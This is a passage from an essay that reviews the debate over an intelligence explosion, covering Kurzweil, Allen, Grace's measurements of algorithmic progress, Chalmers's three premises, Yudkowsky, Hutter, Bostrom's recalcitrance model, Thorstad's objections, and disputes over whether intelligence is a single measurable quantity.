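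He also argued that imitating the brain would not require ever more complex software. He estimated that the genome, with its repetitions removed, holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much. The genome can be so short because it specifies a process in which the wiring starts out partly random and then organises itself as the person encounters the world. Neural networks and other self-organising methods work in a similar way, so they can become complex without the brittleness of hand-written rules.

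Later evidence supports this part of the reply, since the code that trains a modern language model is tiny compared with the billions of numbers the model learns. But a short program can be very hard to find, and natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find the one in the genome.

Lanier had also complained that few essential algorithms scale well, meaning that a problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long. Kurzweil replied that the brain works in real time despite its slow connections, so efficient parallel methods must exist. That inference is fair for the tasks that brains do, but engineers would still have to find the methods.

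Kurzweil expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. He wrote that the acceleration described by his law would continue, but that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable.

### The complexity brake

Ten years later, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the plan to copy the brain. In their October 2011 *Technology Review* article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they accepted that machines might one day surpass all human abilities but thought it would take a very long time. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three routes to the necessary software that Allen and Greaves considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch.

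Brain science would have to accelerate massively for scientists to understand the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Allen and Greaves instead expected a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

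In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored his 2005 book. He also repeated his argument that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for every circuit, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. That is true of the brain's initial design, but growth and experience can make the finished circuits differ. Scientists who study an adult brain have to deal with those finished circuits, which can still be very hard to understand even though the genome is small.

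The brake matters most if building AI depends on advances in neuroscience. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came closer to the third route. Engineers trained large neural networks on text and images without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still only partly understand how the networks work.

### Faster solvers for linear programs

Kurzweil's 2011 answer also cited a measurement of software progress in linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources when costs, outputs and limits are all linear. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from a fixed supply of labour and steel. Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, reported that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this 43-million-fold gain to faster processors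 and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

Grötschel's example was probably unusually favourable. *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Bixby, 2002) credits machines and algorithms with a speed-up of about 1,000-fold each since 1987, which together cut a year of computing to about 30 seconds. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) reports that the average speed-up across 677 problems between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3-fold, or about one doubling every three years, though it was over 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 rows (roughly, constraints). The same paper found that from 2001 to 2020 hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for linear programs and 50-fold for those in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

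Large problems gain more from better algorithms because a better algorithm can change how the work grows with problem size. A faster chip divides the time for every problem by roughly the same number. Replacing a method that needs n² steps with one that needs n steps saves a factor of 1,000 when n is 1,000, and a factor of a million when n is a million. Better algorithms can reduce the steep growth in work that Lanier described, which faster chips alone cannot do.

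The computer scientist Edward Lazowska thought such gains made even Moore's Law look trivial. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (Computing Community Consortium, 2011) also reports his caveat that progress is harder to measure in non-numerical tasks. He pointed to speech recognition and computer vision as signs that algorithms had advanced there too.

### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace made the first broad attempt to measure software progress with an intelligence explosion in mind. For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), she gathered competition results, ratings and records for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Where the hardware had stayed the same, she could measure software progress directly. Elsewhere, she estimated the improvement due to faster hardware and subtracted it from the total.

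| Domain | Improvement | Contribution of software |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Solving time down about 19% a year on repeated problems, 2007–2011 | Most of it, on similar hardware |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record up by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
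| Physics simulations | Exponential gains in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | All, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

The table has seven rows because Grace counted chess and Go as one domain. Chess shows how she separated the effects of hardware and software. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, which is a rough measure of what the new hardware contributed. Other lists that had kept their old hardware also showed a large jump at that time. She could not separate the two effects in factoring because the computing time spent on record numbers had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990.

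Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% on those that had taken less than one second. She noted that if times improve more on harder problems, progress on any one problem should slow as it becomes easier. Such a slowdown is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because there are always harder problems to solve.

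Grace concluded that gains from algorithms across the six domains had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. At that rate, if hardware doubles ten times, software adds five to ten doublings, a factor of 32 to 1,024.

Hardware and software gains are harder to separate than these figures suggest. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate in a major image recognition contest to about 15%, when other teams managed about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of neural network they used, told a colleague of Grace's that the method was old and that the team succeeded because of an extremely efficient implementation on graphics chips, which let them train a network in about a week and try many variations. Better hardware had made an existing algorithm much more useful, and simple subtraction cannot assign that gain to either hardware or software.

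Grace called her study a collection of first glances and warned that the sample was probably optimistic, because people report on algorithms that have improved a lot and easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones. Sherry and Thompson later reduced this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) by drawing on 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They found that about half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while for very large problems 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware. Grace's data also rarely included the hours of research behind each gain, so we cannot tell from it whether doubling research effort would double the rate of progress, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

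These measurements refute Lanier's general claim that the core techniques of software had failed to keep up with hardware, at least for many well-defined problems. The studies did not time everyday programs such as word processors, so they do not test his complaint that those programs are slow. The measurements are also not yet evidence about general intelligence, because a solver that becomes 1,000 times faster still solves only the kind of problem its developers built it for.

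## Philosophers' versions and their weakest step, 2010 to 2024

Grace's figures measured past improvements in software, but not whether better software makes the next improvement easier to find. Good had assumed that it would. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made that assumption an explicit premise and said it was probably the best one for opponents to attack.

### Chalmers's three premises

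Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three short premises, each with the condition "absent defeaters".

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
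3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after that.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument commits him to much less than Vinge or Kurzweil had predicted. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He didn't trust forecasts based on hardware, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

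A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a ban, an energy shortage or lack of interest. A missing algorithm is not a defeater, because without it the systems lack the ability and one of the premises is false. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that AI++ will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought that the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation, in people or in the machines. He also reports discussing a possible government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first. In a commentary on the paper, Prinz (2013) concluded that AI++ was "likely, but not quite inevitable", because its likelihood depends on that of defeaters.

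The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, is not clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms usually leave room for improvement, so the adaptability of software helps the argument most directly if people first build AI with them.

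The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, rejected even this step. He argued that learning algorithms often reach a limit on a particular task that no tuning can overcome. Deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech, but people had worked out every improvement to deep learning itself. Walsh said that arguments for a singularity confuse doing a task with getting better at learning, and he called this one of the strongest objections to them. The objection is strong for systems that only recognise speech but weaker for systems that write programs, because improving a learning algorithm is partly a programming task.

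### The proportionality thesis

The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers derives it from the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, steps of 10% reach it in 49 generations. The thesis needs to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for about that many generations.

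Chalmers names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level. Intelligence might be a poor guide to design ability. Or returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5% and then one of 2.5%. This is the same series that would stop Good's machines about 21% above the first one.

His evidence against diminishing returns is brief. He expects a 10% gain in intelligence to produce breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, and points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing produced a computer while the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in this example. It comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available,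 so it cannot show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. It also substitutes design ability for intelligence, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are right. In addition, Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so the example contains no second generation to compare with the first.

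Chalmers argues that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. This fallback is plausible, but relying on it means abandoning the claim that machines will become AI++.

### Blind evolution as a proof of possibility

Chalmers supports his first premise, that there will be AI, partly with an argument from evolution. Natural selection produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. He admits a critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck.

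A selection effect makes the luck objection stronger than it first appears. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that on planets where intelligence does not evolve, nobody exists to notice the failure. Suppose intelligence evolves on either one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, and the universe has far more than a trillion such planets. In both cases observers exist, and all of them live where evolution succeeded, so its success on Earth doesn't tell us which figure is right. If the figure is one in a trillion, the search that produced human intelligence covered about a trillion planets, and engineers don't get nearly that many attempts.

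Some evidence is partly free of this effect. In a 2012 paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed to animals such as octopuses and crows, which evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from our lineage. Humans would be here to observe these animals even if the animals had not become clever, so their abilities suggest that the early steps toward intelligence were not wildly improbable. They are weaker evidence about the last step to human level.

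The selection effect also doesn't weaken another of Chalmers's arguments. If the brain is a machine and people learn to emulate it, they will have AI however lucky the brain's evolution was, because engineers can study a working brain instead of repeating the evolutionary search that produced it. Like Harris's argument from the brain, Chalmers's two arguments make a good case that human-level AI is possible, but they don't establish that people will build it within centuries.

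Natural selection is slow. Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. With a 1% advantage and a population of 10,000, the mutation disappears 98 times out of 100, and otherwise takes about 1,800 generations to spread, or some 46,000 years for humans. A software company can install a 1% improvement on all its machines in a day. But this comparison only covers how fast an improvement spreads after it has been found.

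### The opposing reading of the fossil record

Yudkowsky concluded more boldly that the history of evolution shows no sign of the diminishing returns that would stop an intelligence explosion. He used nuclear fission to frame the dispute, while warning that he wasn't arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

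For AI, k corresponds to the return on intelligence that a system reinvests in improving itself, and the delay is the time each round of improvement takes. Fast software adaptation shortens the delay, but if k is less than 1, a shorter delay only makes the process die out sooner.

Yudkowsky used human ancestors to estimate the return. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He argued that the second interval should have been far longer if each improvement had been much harder than the last. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the gain in intelligence did not require an exponential increase in hardware.

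His best argument starts from the energy the human brain uses, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and more thinking had little further value, natural selection should have kept the saving and shrunk the brain. Brains instead grew as they became more efficient, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He reasoned that if a constant outside pressure could produce steady gains this way, a mind that applied its growing ability to its own design should improve at an accelerating rate.

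One objection to this reading is that selection may have concentrated more and more on brains as humans came to compete by intelligence, in which case the later progress took far more selection than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but replies that it can't have hidden steeply falling returns, because a mutation with a tiny benefit would probably never have spread. Another objection is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may have come from language, which let knowledge accumulate across many people, and that it might not be possible to cross that threshold a second time. He answers that machines able to copy complete skills to each other might communicate as far above our level as we do above a chimpanzee's, though he grants that the extra benefit could be smaller.

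The selection effect is another problem for arguments from dates. Suppose two steps would each normally take far longer than the time available, and the second is a thousand times harder than the first. On the rare planets where both happen in time, each takes on average a third of the period, so the dates look evenly spaced despite the difference in difficulty. The effect applies to very improbable events, not to the gradual spread of many small mutations, so it matters less if brains improved gradually, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

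The fossil record is decent evidence that returns did not collapse between apes and humans, but it contains no minds above human level, where the explosion would have to occur. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that the difficulty of improving intelligence almost certainly differs for evolution, human engineers and AI systems.

### A speed explosion that nobody inside would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis but asked what exactly would explode. He distinguished a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level.

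His main example is a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. Suppose the simulation's owners run all of it a thousand times faster. The inhabitants think a thousand times faster, but their clocks, conversations and weather speed up equally. A year of their lives now takes less than nine hours of our time. They notice nothing unless they can see our world, which seems to have slowed down. They make the same decisions as before, so they are no more intelligent.

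If only the inhabitants speed up, they can think longer about each observation and should decide better, but they receive less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects that more thinking can extract only so much from a limited amount of information. If the owners instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, each individual stays as intelligent as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no reason to assume that this continues as the society grows without limit.

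A speed explosion could still matter enormously to people outside the simulation. A simulated mathematician who needs a thousand years to prove a theorem would deliver the proof in one of our years. The speedup helps only with work the inhabitants can do without waiting for the outside world. An experiment on real cells would seem a thousand times slower to them than it does to us.

Walsh made the simplest version of the point by adapting Vinge's remark that a fast-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* cites Kaj Sotala's reply that an AGI system might also develop powerful mental representations, and so quickly surpass humans in the quality of its thought. That might well happen, but it would be an advantage in addition to speed, so Sotala implicitly accepts that speed alone is not enough.

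Hutter also found an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated world with fixed computing resources, "even with algorithmic improvements". This is nearly the opposite of the crossing-lines argument, which relies on software changing quickly while the hardware stays the same. But he gave little support for his claim, and the software gains of the previous decades show that a fixed machine can at least become thousands of times faster at particular problems.

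### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the dispute into a single relation, which Thorstad sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. Fast adaptation increases optimisation power. If developers can test a change in an hour instead of a month, they do more design work per year, but this doesn't reduce the work needed for the next unit.

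In Bostrom's best-known example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow from a simple equation. Let I be the machine's intelligence, starting at 1. Outside designers contribute one unit of effort and the machine contributes I units, and recalcitrance R falls as 1/I:

dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R = a(1 + I)I

The constant a is set so that the outside designers alone would double I every 18 months. The results differ greatly depending on how recalcitrance behaves, even with the same effort and starting speed.

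| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

If everyone involved worked twice as fast, every time in the table would halve. If they worked a thousand times faster, even the last row would shrink to about two years, so speed matters a great deal to anyone living through the process. But a constant increase in speed cannot turn the slowing growth in the last row into an explosion. The times to double are also fairly similar across the rows, so it would be hard to tell from the early stages which row applied.

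The argument therefore depends on the reason for expecting recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom argues from history that if computers doubled in capability every 18 months while the effort spent on them stayed roughly constant, each additional unit of capability must have become easier to gain. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. He cites economists who found that each doubling took about 18 times as much semiconductor research in 2014 as in 1971, and he concludes that recalcitrance rose.

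That conclusion doesn't follow from the chip figures alone. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, and later doublings added far more transistors than earlier ones. With one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period. By the end, a doubling took eighteen times the effort but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If transistors were a measure of intelligence, Bostrom's model would still produce an explosion, only somewhat later. Thorstad's case needs his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, so the dispute is partly about how to measure intelligence.

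### The strongest objections and the replies to them

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim because it requires very fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude. Human population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and Walsh in 2016 expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years. Both dispute the explosion, but neither tries to show that AGI will not arrive.

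Thorstad's first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Better researchers would not bring back the easy ideas, so AI researchers would face the same decline. The best direct reply is Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution, in which improving brains apparently did not become much harder over several million years. A second reply is that AI could multiply both the number and the skill of researchers at the same time. Neither reply settles whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of research, a balance that economists express as the returns parameter.

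Bottlenecks can also limit improvement. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time becomes negligible and the remaining tenth cannot improve, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around whatever is holding it back. It would rewrite its code and rent existing computers before waiting for new chip factories. The tenfold limit also applies only while the system keeps the same algorithm, and researchers in linear programming gained much of their speed by replacing slow methods. Still, a replacement must exist and somebody must find it, and some delays, such as waiting for the result of a biological experiment, may be unavoidable.

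Physical limits are real but probably distant. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and that each new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Walsh adds that computation has limits too. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each extra item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. He concedes that practical shortcuts often work well where exact solutions are out of reach. Chalmers had granted that physics and computation may limit intelligence, but he saw little reason to think that people are near those limits. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the maximum. Hutter is less sure. He notes that nobody can play noughts and crosses better than the perfect strategy, however fast they think, and that one formal measure of general intelligence also has a maximum. He doubts that people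 are close to it, but says he cannot rule it out.

The last objection is that large increases in computing power bring much smaller gains in performance. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection by arguing that algorithms matter more than hardware, citing the modest growth of the human brain. If he is right, software could still drive an explosion despite weak returns to hardware. The objection does refute forecasts that equate computing power with intelligence, though the earlier warning that Elo ratings are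 logarithmic still applies.

Walsh also questioned why the runaway should begin at human level, since Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are not as special as we think. Human level is a less arbitrary starting point than it sounds, because humans do the AI research at present and a machine that matched the best researchers could join or replace them. But the relevant threshold is skill at AI research, which need not coincide with AGI. Chalmers accepts that self-improvement could in principle start below human level, and one version of his argument replaces intelligence with narrower abilities such as programming. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of Walsh's six objections with material from his earlier work. He did not claim certainty either, and only leaned toward a singularity happening.

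### What fast adaptation contributes

The argument for an explosion depends on the proportionality thesis, which is also the premise with the least evidence. Supporters can point to the fossil record up to the human level and to one example from the start of computing. Critics have good evidence that research usually gets harder, but none of it comes from research done by machines whose ability rises with their discoveries. The thesis remains open, so it is too early either to call an explosion inevitable or to agree with Thorstad that the prediction of one is uncontroversially false.

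The speed of adaptation would matter a great deal if the thesis were true. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that gains only 0.1% an hour. If the owner reinvests the gains every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. Software is the natural candidate for this kind of growth because its developers can act on each improvement almost at once.

The comparison assumes that every hour brings the same percentage gain. If each hourly gain were instead 1% smaller than the one before (0.1%, then 0.099%, and so on), the investment would grow by only about 10.5% in total, nearly all of it in the first three weeks, even though it still compounded every hour. The slow investment would easily outgrow it. Fast adaptation would speed up an explosion if returns held steady and bring on a plateau sooner if they diminished, so it is not evidence for the proportionality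 thesis.

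## Whether intelligence is one quantity, 2017 to 2019

Both sides of the dispute over returns assume that intelligence is a quantity. A 10% gain in intelligence is meaningful only if people and machines can be measured on the same scale, and if that scale doesn't depend on the preferences of whoever designs it. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher François Chollet each denied that such a scale exists. Its defenders' two candidates were a statistical factor that psychologists find in test scores and a formula that two computer scientists had published ten years earlier.

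### The general factor in people

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He explained this by a general factor, or g, a single statistical dimension that typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation among people's scores on a set of tests. Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Universal Intelligence* that most psychologists think IQ tests reliably measure something important, since the scores are stable and predict academic success. Experts disagree about whether the tests measure all of intelligence.

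The biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man* that Spearman had mistaken a mathematical summary for a thing inside the head. The same correlations also fit Louis Thurstone's earlier description, which had no general factor but seven "primary mental abilities", including number facility, verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation. Psychologists answered that scores on these abilities also correlate with one another, so a general factor reappears one level up. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 400 sets of test data, arranged abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top and narrower abilities below it. On this view, a person can have a high g and also an unusually good ear for music.

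The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in a 2007 essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*, pointing out that whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, factor analysis produces a general factor, whatever caused the correlations. He drew on a model that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent abilities and each test uses 500 of them, picked at random. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, one factor accounts for about 55% of the variation, although the model contains no general ability.

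Defenders of g reply that it does not depend on which tests a psychologist chooses. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the scores of 436 adults on three sets of tests and found that the general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly. This is good evidence that g is stable, but it doesn't show what causes g. Thomson's model predicts the same result, because in his model two tests from different sets share as many abilities, on average, as two tests from the same set.

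Even if the defenders are right about the cause, g describes differences within a population. If everyone in a group could see equally well, eyesight would have no effect on the group's general factor, however much they all relied on it. Correlations found in one population also may not hold in another. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is good at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. The factor analyses that researchers later ran on AI models have the same limitation, since they describe differences among those models.

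IQ scores don't supply a unit either. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists now fit scores to a bell curve instead, with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means someone did better than about 98% of a reference group, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average. Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of relative measure for machines because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and each new generation would change the reference group.

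### A formula for any agent

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale instead. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Each environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, between 0 and 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

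Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

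The formula sensibly gives the chess machine Deep Blue a very low score, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher. But Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they thought it might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can simply calculate the answer, because no program can compute K for every environment. A machine could overtake people on this scale, but its score could not keep growing exponentially, because the scale has a maximum.

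The more serious objection is that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine can change the length of the shortest program for each task. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, and agent B earns the reverse. If the shortest programs on one machine are 10 bits for the maze and 13 for the card game, the maze counts eight times as much, and A's combined score is more than four times B's. If those lengths are swapped on another machine, B wins by the same margin. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

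Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be. For any computable way of behaving, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. The machine does this by giving a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum this way. Leike and Hutter considered such machines unnatural, but they had no accepted test for a natural one, and an earlier mathematical attempt to find one had failed.

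The weights raise a further problem even on an ordinary reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters, which is surely too little to describe most human jobs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Legg and Hutter did show that an absolute scale can be defined, but it depends on the choice of reference machine, which can matter as much as a psychologist's choice of tests.

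### Kelly's squirrels and calculators

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017) argued against the idea that intelligence is a ladder with small animals at the bottom, humans higher up and AI above them. He compared it with the old ladder of evolution, which is mistaken because every living species has some three billion years of ancestors, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. No one has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AI will produce many kinds of mind that differ from the human mind but do not rank above it.

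CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* reviews Kelly's five main claims and finds the case unconvincing. His conclusion about "smarter than humans" goes too far. A student who beats another in every school subject is the better student however the subjects are weighted. The weights affect the ranking only when each student wins some subjects. Having many dimensions therefore makes some comparisons arbitrary, but not all. Kelly's squirrel example shows that people are not better than squirrels at everything, but to rule out superhuman AI, he also has to show that no machine will ever be better than people at everything.

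He argues that engineers cannot optimise every feature at once, so a general device does worse at each job than a specialised one. He notes that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The trade-off is real when the budget is fixed, but with more resources or better methods, one design can beat another on every feature. A modern phone is a better camera, map and calculator than a phone from 2007. An AGI system would also only have to match people, not the best specialised program for each job.

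Kelly's comparison with physical machines fits software less well. Nobody can build a crane that is also a racing car, but one computer can store a thousand programs and run whichever a job needs. Kelly grants that machines as a class can already outdo any individual person physically. A system that chose the right program for each mental task would combine a class of programs into a single competitor. Somebody would still have to supply a program for every ability and a reliable way to choose among them, so this casts doubt on Kelly's prediction but doesn't refute it.

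Kelly also found no evidence that AI's abilities were doubling at regular intervals. When he asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. The same history looks exponential or linear depending on the unit chosen, as with the chess ratings that Ord described. This gives both Kelly and Kurzweil reason to be less confident.

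### Chollet on bodies, culture and environment

Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* later in 2017. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human. A human brain in an octopus's body, he wrote, might not learn to use the eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

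Chollet based his mathematical argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when every possible problem counts equally. But that condition doesn't hold in the real world, and nobody could learn anything if it did. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, for example, the next toss after a thousand heads in a row is still as likely to be tails as heads. Legg and Hutter had given much the same answer, since their formula doesn't weight environments equally.

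Yudkowsky used coins to show what "more general" can mean. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and very poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts to the tosses, giving heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After a couple of hundred tosses it does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 0.73 coin, and it does equally well on a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and can see the pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that a third of the tosses are heads. This ordering is informal and assumes a world with patterns in it, but it makes sense of the claim that people are more general than octopuses, since people have walked on the Moon, which is nothing like the places where they evolved.

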